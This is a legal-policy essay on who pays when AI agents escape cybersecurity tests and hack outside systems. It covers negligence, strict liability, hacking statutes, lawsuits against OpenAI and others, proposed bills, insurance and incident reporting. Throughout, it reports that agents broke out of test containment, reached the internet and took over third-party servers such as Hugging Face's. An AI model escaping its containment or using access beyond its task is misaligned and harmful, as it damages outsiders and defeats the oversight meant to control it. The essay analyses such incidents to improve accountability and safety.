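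The Hugging Face attack shows what evidence of breach might look like. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that is suing OpenAI, alleges that agents reached the internet by 26 May and took control of the download service on 26 June. If those dates are right, OpenAI took nine days to discover the takeover and resumed testing two days later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks. OpenAI could answer that the signs were ambiguous and that it rebuilt the service with tighter settings before resuming. A jury could reasonably side with either party on the early signs, but the quick restart is harder to defend.

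OpenAI has also responded to California's suit by pointing out that every major laboratory has the same problem. That argument would help in a negligence case, but only up to a point. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners provided radios at the time. The appeals court still held the owners liable, reasoning that an entire industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

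Causation should be fairly simple to prove once the developer's logs connect its agent to the server. Cases about released models often involve a user who misused the model, and a court may decide that the user's act breaks the chain of causation. An internal test involves no such user. The developer could still blame the hosting company's security. Hugging Face's investigators found two flaws in the company's dataset processor, IBTimes UK reports. In California, a jury can reduce an award by the victim's share of the fault, so a $40,000 award would become $32,000 if the jury put 20 per cent of the fault on the hosting company.

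### Losses that negligence law leaves out

Negligence law mostly compensates injury, property damage and the financial losses that follow from them. It usually excludes pure economic loss, which is financial loss without injury to the claimant or damage to their property.

The classic English example is *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972). A contractor cut a power cable and stopped a steelworks' furnace. The steelworks recovered £368 for the metal spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It could not recover £1,767 in profit on four more batches it would have melted while the power was off, because that loss, though also caused by the power cut, did not come from damage to its property.

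By the same logic, the online shop in the invented case would probably recover nothing, because the agent damaged the hosting company's server, not the shop's property. California's Supreme Court took this approach in 2019 in a case about a huge gas leak near Los Angeles that had driven residents from their homes. Local businesses lost customers, but the court refused to let them recover purely financial losses. It worried that liability would have no clear limit, because a large accident can cause financial losses for an almost unlimited number of people.

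What the hosting company can recover depends on whether deleted files count as damaged property. American courts have disagreed about this in insurance disputes. In 2000, a federal court in Arizona accepted that a company had suffered physical damage when a power failure wiped its computers' settings. In a 2003 case about America Online's software, a federal appeals court held that data was not tangible property. If a court followed the Arizona decision, the hosting company could claim its repair costs and probably the resulting lost sales. If it followed the appeals court, the company might recover nothing in negligence.

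Many of the intrusions of 2026 would fall on the wrong side of this line. The attack on RubyGems forced its maintainers to suspend new registrations, but their property probably suffered no damage in the legal sense. The main loss from a break-in is often staff time, which is the kind of loss negligence law covers least.

### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Under strict liability, the hosting company would not have to prove carelessness. In English law, the doctrine goes back to the House of Lords' 1868 decision in *Rylands v Fletcher*. Water from a mill owner's new reservoir broke through disused shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but he had to pay because he had brought onto his land something likely to do damage if it escaped.

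English judges have greatly narrowed the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, on liability for dangerous things that escape from land, and it may not cover an agent that gets out of a test. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords confined the rule to exceptionally dangerous and unusual uses of land, and to claimants with an interest in the land affected. A hosting company that rents space in a data centre may have no such interest. It's also debatable whether anything escapes, since the model usually stays on the developer's machines and sends commands over the network.

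American courts ask whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not "of common usage" and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

The common-usage condition probably favours the hosting company. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that developing frontier models could conceivably qualify as abnormally dangerous, and few companies test them. But the Restatement treats electricity transmission as common even where one company does all of it, because power lines are everywhere. A developer could argue that AI is now just as familiar. The hosting company could reply that although millions of people use AI, hardly any run hacking agents with the safeguards removed.

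The reasonable-care condition is harder to meet, because a well-contained test should not harm outsiders. The danger seems to come from poor containment rather than from testing itself. In 1990 a federal appeals court reasoned similarly about a toxic chemical that had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. It refused to impose strict liability because careful handling could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was sufficient.

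The hosting company's negligence and strict liability claims are therefore in tension. Evidence that the developer could easily have prevented the escape helps to prove negligence, but it weakens the strict liability claim by suggesting that careful developers can run such tests safely. If the developer argues that even the best precautions would have failed, it comes close to admitting that the tests are abnormally dangerous. The hosting company can plead both claims and rely on whichever one the evidence supports. The case for strict liability will become stronger if agents keep escaping from tests despite developers' serious efforts to contain them.

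Courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect them to hesitate here, and note that courts usually refuse to hold manufacturers strictly liable on this ground once a dangerous object has left their control. That limit would not protect a developer during a test, because the developer still has the model.

### Product liability

Product liability law has the reverse limitation, since it generally applies only once a company has supplied a product to somebody. American law holds sellers and distributors responsible for defective products, in some states under rules close to strict liability. Courts have mostly declined to treat software alone as a product, but this may be changing. Dickinson Wright points to *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal court in Florida allowed product claims against an AI chatbot company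 to proceed. Such a ruling would help the hosting company little, because the developer never sold or distributed the model that attacked it.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product, a question American courts have not settled. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 directive. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, which should be easy to prove for a model under test in California.

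It is less clear whether the Directive covers internal deployment. A company can put a product into service under the Directive without selling it, by using it for the first time in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. If the developer's Dublin office used the unreleased model to write software, a lawyer could argue that this put the model into service. The developer would reply that a test is not a use in this sense, and a test outside the EU would not qualify anyway.

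The hosting company's claim would also fail because only individuals can claim under the Directive, which excludes damage to property or data used for professional purposes. A student could meet both conditions if an agent deleted family photographs from her home server, but the developer could still argue in its defence that it had never released the model. Outside the Directive, she would depend on her own country's ordinary negligence law, because the European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made fault-based AI claims easier to prove.

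### Computer-crime law

The computer-crime statutes fit the agent's behaviour very well but were written for people who mean to break in. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. A victim with losses of at least $5,000 can sue under the Act as well as report the crime. Those losses include the cost of investigating the break-in and restoring data, and revenue lost during an outage, so the hosting company would avoid most of the difficulty with purely financial losses.

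However, it would have to show that the developer intended to access its server, and the developer intended the agent to hack only a practice machine. The CFAA also expressly bars civil claims for the negligent design of software, so carelessness in building or configuring the agent would not be enough.

California's equivalent, section 502 of the Penal Code, gives the victim a slightly better chance. It covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. A developer can cause access through a tool without acting on the server directly, but must still have acted knowingly to be liable. The victim can also recover the reasonable cost of checking whether the intruder altered or damaged the system.

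LASST's suit against OpenAI relies on section 502 and cites METR's finding that some agents described their own conduct as outside the task and unethical. This is evidence about the agents, but it does not obviously show what the company knew. If the law treats a model as a tool, the text in its logs is not automatically the company's knowledge, especially when no employee had read it. Section 1714.46 prevents OpenAI from blaming the agents, but LASST must still prove every part of the offence, including what OpenAI knew.

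Knowledge is much easier to prove after a warning. If staff learned on Monday that agents were entering strangers' servers and let the run continue until Wednesday, a court could reasonably find that they acted knowingly from Monday on. Knowledge would be harder to prove if the only warning was an automatic alert that nobody had read. That situation could be important, because in the episode of 20 September OpenAI's systems detected an escaped agent within minutes but the run continued for two hours.

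English criminal law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* says the Computer Misuse Act 1990 is harder to apply if the fault was careless or reckless containment of a system. The gap may be right in principle. Keith's *Panel* (2026) describes an October panel in Washington where experts warned against assuming that a developer has criminal intent whenever its agent acts unlawfully.

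### Tests that a contractor runs

Many developers hire others to test their models, which raises the question of who should pay for any harm the tests cause. On 6 August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet and hacked another company. According to an Associated Press report carried by SHOOTonline, Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" during cybersecurity testing by Irregular, the contractor that also ran the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems.

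Calling the fault a "misconfiguration" does not establish who was responsible for it. The contractor may have opened a connection by mistake, the developer may have asked for the wrong settings, or each may have thought the other had closed the connection. Anthropic described its own cases as a misunderstanding between the two companies. A court would want to know who built the test environment, who could change its network settings, who wrote the model's instructions and who was watching the logs.

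Suppose a contractor had left the connection open in the invented case. The hosting company could sue the contractor directly for negligence. A business is generally liable for its own carelessness but not for that of an independent contractor it hires. The developer supplied a model that it knew could hack, chose to remove the safeguards and could have checked the network before the test, so a court could find both the developer and the contractor careless. In California, each would then be liable for all of the hosting company's recoverable economic losses, and the two could argue between themselves about how to divide them.

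Exceptions also exist for unusually risky work. A business that orders such work may be liable for a contractor's failure to take special precautions, because it should not be able to avoid responsibility by hiring someone else. The mill owner in *Rylands* had hired contractors to build his reservoir. They found the old mine shafts and failed to seal them properly, but the mill owner still had to pay. If a court treated hacking tests as a comparable danger, the developer would be liable even if the contractor had made every mistake.

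The developer and the contractor can agree in their contract which of them finally bears the loss, but the contract cannot reduce the hosting company's rights. This matters because a contractor may be too small to pay for serious damage. It also gives the developer a good reason to check a contractor's settings before handing over a model.

### The suits against developers

Hugging Face is the most obvious claimant of 2026, but it has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to publish the agents' full records and provide $100 million in computing power, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. OpenAI had agreed to neither when the article appeared in July. Hugging Face later indicated that it would not take legal action, and Nvidia agreed to buy it. A victim that does business with AI companies may well prefer a private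 deal to a lawsuit, but such a deal sets no legal precedent for later victims.

Others have sued instead. The table covers the four suits that deal most directly with how companies develop and test models.

| | Filed in 2026 | Legal basis | Main demand | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Florida v OpenAI and Sam Altman** | 1 June; injunction motion on 28 September | Deceptive practices, public nuisance, breach of duty of care | No new models without outside approval; limits on ChatGPT | Motion pending in mid-November |
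| **LASST v OpenAI** | 29 September | Unfair Competition Law, based on section 502 | An order against unauthorised access to outside computers | OpenAI contesting it in early November |
| **Four nonprofits v five developers** | 12 November | Unfair Competition Law, based on public nuisance | A halt to further development of advanced models | No ruling in November |
| **California v OpenAI** | 16 November | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | Changes to testing, civil penalties, surrender of profits | No ruling in November |

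The plaintiffs in the four cases mostly want to change what the companies do in future, and the laws they use are designed for that. None of them is seeking compensation for the owner of a damaged server.

California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to act because Hugging Face would not. LASST knows of no AI agent that has hacked LASST itself, so it is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff treat a business's violation of another law as unfair competition. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property as a result. LASST claims that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief officials and the public about the attack.

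A 2023 California Supreme Court decision gives this some support. In a case between the California Medical Association and the insurer Aetna, the court held that an organisation can qualify if it spends staff time responding to a threat to its existing mission, as long as that time is not preparation for the lawsuit itself. OpenAI could argue that giving briefings is LASST's normal work. Even if that objection fails, LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, as section 502 requires.

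OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". According to Dickinson Wright, the company also points to the technical report it published and its decisions to slow development and to hold back a model that did not meet its safety standards. These steps may persuade a judge that an injunction is unnecessary, but they don't determine whether the July attack was unlawful.

Florida's suit predates the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General James Uthmeier filed it over ChatGPT's effects on children and other users. EPIC lists the suit's claims as deceptive practices, public nuisance and breach of a duty of care to Florida consumers. In its motion of 28 September, the state cites the later incidents to argue that OpenAI cannot control its technology. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, Uthmeier argues that the state need only show a substantial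 likelihood of winning, without separately proving irreparable harm.

Even under that lower legal test, the link to internal testing is weak. A law against deceiving consumers can cover what OpenAI told Floridians about safety, but it does not obviously let a judge decide how the company trains models in California. OpenAI replied that it had paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the company also offered to work with Florida on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

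California's attorney general has the most direct case about testing. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its tests and that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a condition that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state will ask the court to weigh the potential harm to outsiders against the social value of unsafe testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The doctrine is fairly broad in California, where an appeals court in 2017 accepted a nuisance claim against companies that had promoted lead paint. But the state would still have to show that break-ins at separate organisations amount to harm to the public.

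The proposed penalties are small unless the court counts many violations. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 reported incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000, which is less than OpenAI spends in a day searching its logs. If each of the 700 agents in the July attack counted as one, the total for that attack would be $3.5 million. An order controlling how OpenAI runs its tests would affect the company much more than either sum.

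The nonprofits' suit extends the nuisance argument to Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division as well as OpenAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites both the 2026 incidents and executives' warnings about catastrophe. This suit is the most ambitious and probably the least likely to succeed in full, because a court that found some tests unlawful could order many remedies short of halting development. Eight states also sued OpenAI in October, mainly over harm to ChatGPT users.

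The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential harm to consumers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false claims about safety. Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, told the October panel that this power could apply to companies using AI and that the focus would be on the company's conduct. The inquiry does not establish that any company broke the law, and the hosting company could not sue under the FTC Act for its own losses.

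### Whether existing law is enough

The UKJT thinks that AI raises no greater difficulty for English common law than earlier new technologies did, and that judges can extend existing rules case by case. Its statements do not bind the courts, but judges have relied on an earlier one about cryptocurrency. Whitmer also believes that existing law covers these incidents, at OpenAI and elsewhere, and that somebody needs to enforce it.

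The invented case partly supports Van der Merwe and colleagues. If an identified developer carelessly lets an agent destroy a stranger's equipment, ordinary negligence law can handle the claim without a new statute. They also see an advantage in judging care after the event, because a court can consider the technology as it was at the time, while a regulator's detailed rules may be out of date. A company that has followed every regulation can still be negligent, which gives it a reason to do more than regulations require.

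There is less reason to share the UKJT's confidence about how well the law would work for victims in practice. English courts can adapt a doctrine only when somebody brings a case, and most good claims settle before judgment. The hosting company could easily spend more on lawyers and technical experts than the $40,000 it paid for repairs. It might also wait years for a final decision, and until then other developers would not learn from the case what standard of care a court expects.

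Van der Merwe and colleagues add that a developer can't pay more than it has, so the threat of damages gives it little extra reason to prevent a disaster that would cost many times its total assets. They conclude that liability should support regulation but can't replace it.

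## Proposals to extend liability, and their effect on testing and reporting

Hacking law offers little help to the hosting company in the invented case, because the company would have to prove that the developer meant its agent to enter the server or knew that it was doing so. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want to relax that requirement. According to Dickinson Wright, they announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, the day after a Senate hearing on rogue agents.

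### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The bill sets different standards for operators, who run agents, and developers, who build them. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the federal hacking law (the CFAA) would apply to an operator that knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack, yet failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences.

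Recklessness usually means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk. A computer program can't easily meet that description, so a court would probably ask what the operator knew. Liability is easier to establish under the developer standard, because "reason to know" and "reasonable safeguards" are negligence terms, and a company could be liable under them even if no one on its staff had noticed the danger.

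Hawley has described the liability standard in different ways. In an op-ed quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he promised liability for companies that design agents "in a reckless fashion". Recklessness would be harder to prove than the standard in the bill. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, quotes him telling the hearing that whoever makes a faulty product has to pay for the harm, which sounds much closer to strict liability. But under the bill, the hosting company would have to show that the safeguards were unreasonable.

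MeriTalk's account of the bill mentions no exemption for unreleased models, and the developer standard fits internal tests well. A company that runs a test to measure how well its model hacks can hardly deny having reason to know that the model hacks. It would argue that its containment was a reasonable safeguard, and the case would depend on the same facts as a negligence claim, such as shared credentials, early alerts and how soon testing resumed. The company would probably count as an operator too. If a contractor such as Irregular ran the test, the contractor would be the operator and the developer would keep its own liability. The bill would still be safer if it covered testing expressly, because a lawyer could argue that a company evaluating an agent is not yet operating it.

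The hosting company could also recover more than it would in a negligence claim if its civil claim worked like an existing CFAA claim, which covers investigation costs and lost sales. The online shop's position would remain uncertain.

Murphy says the bill would force the heads of AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time". Criminal liability might deter executives even when their company is rich enough to absorb a large damages award, because they can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. Convictions would probably be rare, since a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the safeguards were unreasonable, in a field with few settled standards.

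### Other proposals in Congress

Hawley also introduced an earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025 with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. It would treat AI systems as products. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, private parties, the attorney general and state attorneys general could sue developers on grounds that include defective design and failure to warn. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which argues that the bill would set back American AI, quotes failure to exercise reasonable care as another ground. Hawley presented the bill as a way for parents and consumers to sue over products that harm them. It seems a poor fit for internal tests, because the owner of a server that an unreleased model broke into is not a consumer of that model.

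One clause would apply the Act to any suit filed after it becomes law, even if the harm happened earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary. This could help people who have already suffered a loss, but it can't change how carefully companies ran tests that are already finished.

Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a liability bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Third parties are the right group to help, because product law protects them less well than it protects customers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the bill alongside the Hawley–Murphy bill as a new ground for suing over hacking incidents.

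In September, Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) were negotiating something closer to regulation, a "duty of care" for AI developers. Under the proposal, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products.

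In a negligence case, the victim has to prove carelessness after the harm, whereas the Senate proposal would require the developer to prove care to an official beforehand. The duty would therefore not depend on a victim discovering the harm. But Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable", and the duty has little content until someone defines that. The duty alone also would not compensate the hosting company. Negotiators were also considering blocking some state AI laws. If they drafted the block broadly enough to cover ordinary negligence claims, victims could end up worse off.

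Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. A separate discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm on both developers and the businesses that deploy their systems, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

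The top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, Maria Cantwell, prefers standards and audits to lawsuits. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes her plan for federal standards on catastrophic risks, including agents that escape from secure tests. Cantwell and Trahan published their proposals on the same day, 7 October (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Cantwell's plan would require audits before a developer releases a model, but a dangerous internal test might happen before the audit.

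Congress had not agreed on any of these proposals by early December. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists safety standards, independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting and transparency rules as the leading proposals, but not liability. Cruz hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Sponsors of the pending bills will have to reintroduce them in January.

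### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Some legal scholars would go further than any of these bills. In *Reservoirs of Danger* (2007), the law professor Danielle Citron compared large databases of personal information to the mill owner's reservoir in *Rylands v Fletcher*. She argued that the operators should pay for leaks even if they had been careful, partly because the technology was changing too fast for courts to settle what reasonable care required. This rule, known as strict liability, also gives a company a reason to consider whether it needs such a large database at all, whereas under negligence it need only consider whether it is guarding the database properly. A developer under strict liability would similarly have to consider whether a hacking test needs a thousand agents or a route to the internet.

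In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes treating the training and deployment of advanced AI models as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable for resulting harm. He also wants courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for incidents that could easily have been much worse. Since no developer could pay for a true catastrophe, these damages would make developers pay earlier, after smaller accidents that arise from the same risk.

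Suppose a test has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster. The expected harm is $1 million per test. If the same weakness leads to a small escape in 5 per cent of tests, punitive damages of $20 million per escape would cost the developer the same $1 million per test on average.

This is clever, but nobody knows whether the chance is one in a million or one in a hundred million, and the award should be a hundred times smaller in the second case. A minor escape would also cost the developer $20 million, which would give it a very strong reason not to report the kind of incident that a reporting system needs to collect.

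Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. The usual model for insuring a dangerous industry is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear power in the United States. Each reactor operator must buy private insurance, currently about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which makes around $16 billion available. After a serious accident, operators give up the defence that they were not at fault. In exchange, the Act caps their liability and leaves Congress to decide how to handle losses above the cap.

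Cristian Trout proposes something similar for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Frontier developers would have strict but limited liability, backed by compulsory insurance, for events that cause or could easily have caused a catastrophe. Their liability would also be exclusive, so the developer alone would be liable to victims, even if a contractor was at fault. The hosting company would then not have to argue over whether the developer or the contractor left a connection open.

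An AI pool would be much smaller than the nuclear one. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each contributed as much as an operator pays for one reactor, the shared fund would hold about $1 billion, roughly SB 53's threshold for catastrophic property damage. Insurers also have hardly any experience with escaped AI agents, whereas they have covered reactors for decades. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

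An insurer that does offer cover can charge less to a developer that contains its tests properly. But it pays only the claims that victims bring, so it has no more reason than the developer to help an unsuspecting victim find out what happened.

### Europe after the AI Liability Directive

The European Commission took a more modest approach in the AI Liability Directive it proposed in 2022. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. Under certain conditions, the court could also have presumed that the company's fault had led to the system's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

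Opponents of the proposal thought the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive were enough. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led the European Parliament's work on it, argued that withdrawal would leave legal uncertainty that favours large technology companies. In a July 2025 study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, Andrea Bertolini criticised the withdrawn text as too weak and recommended strict liability for high-risk systems.

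Neither version would have helped the hosting company much. In the AI Act, "high-risk" refers mainly to uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, and does not cover a laboratory's hacking test. The presumption could have applied to other systems if the claimant would otherwise have found causation excessively difficult to prove. But it would not have helped the victim of an escaped agent find out which developer has the logs, which is the victim's main need.

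### When liability works better than regulation

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the standard comparison in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether it is likely to be sued, and what each system costs to run.

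Liability works better than regulation when companies know more than regulators about their risks and precautions, because a company facing damages will look for the cheapest precaution itself. Developers know far more than officials about how their tests work, but OpenAI did not know in June 2026 what its agents were saying to each other. A regulator that receives reports from several companies may also recognise a pattern that no single company can see. Some precautions, such as giving each agent its own credential, are simple enough for an official to require without special knowledge.

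A large developer could pay for the damage from all the break-ins of 2026, so liability can work for harm on that scale. It works much less well for a catastrophe, or for a start-up that has $5 million in the bank and rents a powerful agent.

Shavell thought liability would also fail where companies could expect to escape suit, for example because the harm was spread over many people or hard to trace. AI testing fits this description closely. The attack on RubyGems took four months to trace, and most of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing. Even Hugging Face, which knew what had happened, chose not to sue. This is a strong argument for regulation, or for making harm easier to trace.

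The cost of running each system is less conclusive. Courts spend money only when someone sues, whereas a regulator has to inspect companies that never harm anyone. This is a good argument for liability when thousands of small businesses create a risk, but only a few companies train frontier models, so inspecting them would be fairly cheap.

Shavell concluded that it is often best to use both liability and regulation, and AI testing looks like such a case. Liability can govern the details that only developers understand, while regulation covers harm that is too large for them to pay for or too well hidden to trace. The *AI Liability Report* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls for more study of how to combine different approaches to liability for AI agents.

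### How tracing changes what a company does

An example with invented numbers shows how important tracing is. Isolating a test network costs a developer $2 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million harm to outsiders from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected harm falls from $5 million to $1 million. Society's $4 million gain exceeds the $2 million cost, so the company ought to isolate the network.

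Now suppose victims trace the harm to the company only 30 per cent of the time, and the company pays in full whenever they do. Its expected liability is $1.5 million without isolation and $0.3 million with it. Isolation saves the company $1.2 million but costs $2 million, so a company that cares only about money skips it.

If a duty to notify victims raises the chance of tracing to 80 per cent, isolating the network reduces the company's expected liability from $4 million to $0.8 million. The $3.2 million saving exceeds the $2 million cost, so the company takes the precaution. It would do so at any chance of tracing above 50 per cent, because isolation would save $4 million if tracing were certain. The duty to notify thus makes the existing liability effective without changing the rules on fault or damages.

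These figures assume strict liability. Under negligence, a court might accept isolation as reasonable care, so the company would owe nothing for the remaining 1 per cent risk. Isolation would then save it $1.5 million if victims trace the harm 30 per cent of the time and $4 million if they trace it 80 per cent of the time, so it would make the same decisions as under strict liability.

Higher damages could make up for a low chance that victims trace a harm to the company. If they trace 30 per cent of harms, damages of about $333 million for each traced harm would give the company the right incentive on average. But a company with only $40 million can't pay that, or the original $100 million. Even if better notification raised tracing to 80 per cent, isolating the network would save such a company only about $1.3 million, so it still wouldn't do it. Compulsory insurance or a direct order to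 isolate the network would help.

### How liability can backfire

The example assumes that the company keeps records good enough to trace the harm. Krishnan reports that at the September hearing, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government to tell the public more about incidents, while Hawley repeatedly raised liability. Disclosure and liability can conflict, because anything a company records or publishes may help someone sue it.

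Suppose the company can keep poor records, which lower the chance of tracing from 80 per cent back to 30 per cent despite the duty to notify. The table shows the company's expected costs in millions of dollars.

| | Cost of isolation | Expected liability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Isolates, good records** | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| **Isolates, poor records** | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| **Does not isolate, good records** | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
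| **Does not isolate, poor records** | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The cheapest choice for developers is now to keep poor records and leave the network open. If the expected penalty for inadequate records were more than $1.3 million, the cheapest choice would be to isolate the network and keep good records. So a duty to notify may do little unless the law also specifies what records developers must keep and for how long.

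There is evidence that fear of lawsuits affects record-keeping. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who work on responses to data breaches. They found that lawyers often direct the response to keep communications confidential under attorney–client privilege. Some lawyers tell technical investigators not to write a final report or put recommendations in writing. This leaves less written evidence for opponents to find, but also less for the company to learn from. Interviews can't measure how much security suffers as a result. AI companies would probably get the same advice, because they hire lawyers from the same profession.

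American courts can punish a company that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but they have much less power over one that never created the record. The AI Kill Switch Act would partly address this. According to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, companies would have to preserve forensic records, including model weights and telemetry (automatic measurements of what a system did). To close the remaining gap, developers would also need a duty to log agents' actions before anything goes wrong.

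Liability could also reduce testing. Under the Hawley–Murphy standard, for example, a company that tests its model for hacking gains "reason to know" of the danger, while a company that never tests can claim ignorance. A court might reject this claim because everyone in the industry now knows that capable agents can hack, but that argument would be harder to make about a new kind of danger.

Some tests should be postponed, such as a hacking test that a company can't run without serious risk to strangers. But the company might then release the model without the test. If liability is stricter for tests than for releases, where the developer can often blame a user, a company could reduce its legal risk by testing less and releasing sooner. Lawmakers can avoid this by holding developers at least as responsible for harm from a released model they failed to test as for harm from a test.

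There is less evidence about late reporting. Lawyers worry that an early statement will contain an error or an admission, but OpenAI told Hugging Face of the likely link the day OpenAI found it. OpenAI took far longer to tell Services Australia, but nothing in the public record shows that fear of a lawsuit caused the delay. Cooperation does carry a risk, however, since LASST is now using METR's findings against the company that gave METR access.

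### How aviation protects people who report

Civil aviation has dealt with this conflict for half a century. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators found that a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

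The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 the FAA therefore handed the collection of reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works as follows:

- A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a confidential report about something unsafe.
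- NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, removes identifying details and adds the rest to a public database.
- The FAA may not use the report, or information derived from it, to punish the reporter.
- If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the reporter filed within ten days.

The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not show a lack of competence, and if the reporter had no violation in the previous five years. The programme excludes crimes and accidents, and NASA passes reports of these to the authorities with the names still attached.

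By the mid-2020s, ASRS had received about two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. This is good evidence that people will report when they trust the recipient and gain something by it, and weaker evidence that reporting prevents accidents. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over that period. NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how often a problem occurs, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

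Under similar rules, OpenAI staff could have reported the message board in May or the suspicious network activity of 27 June. The ten-day reporting period for the June activity would have ended on 7 July, the day OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. The attack on Hugging Face would have counted as an accident and received no protection. A decision to continue a run after an alarm would also be unprotected, because it would not qualify as inadvertent.

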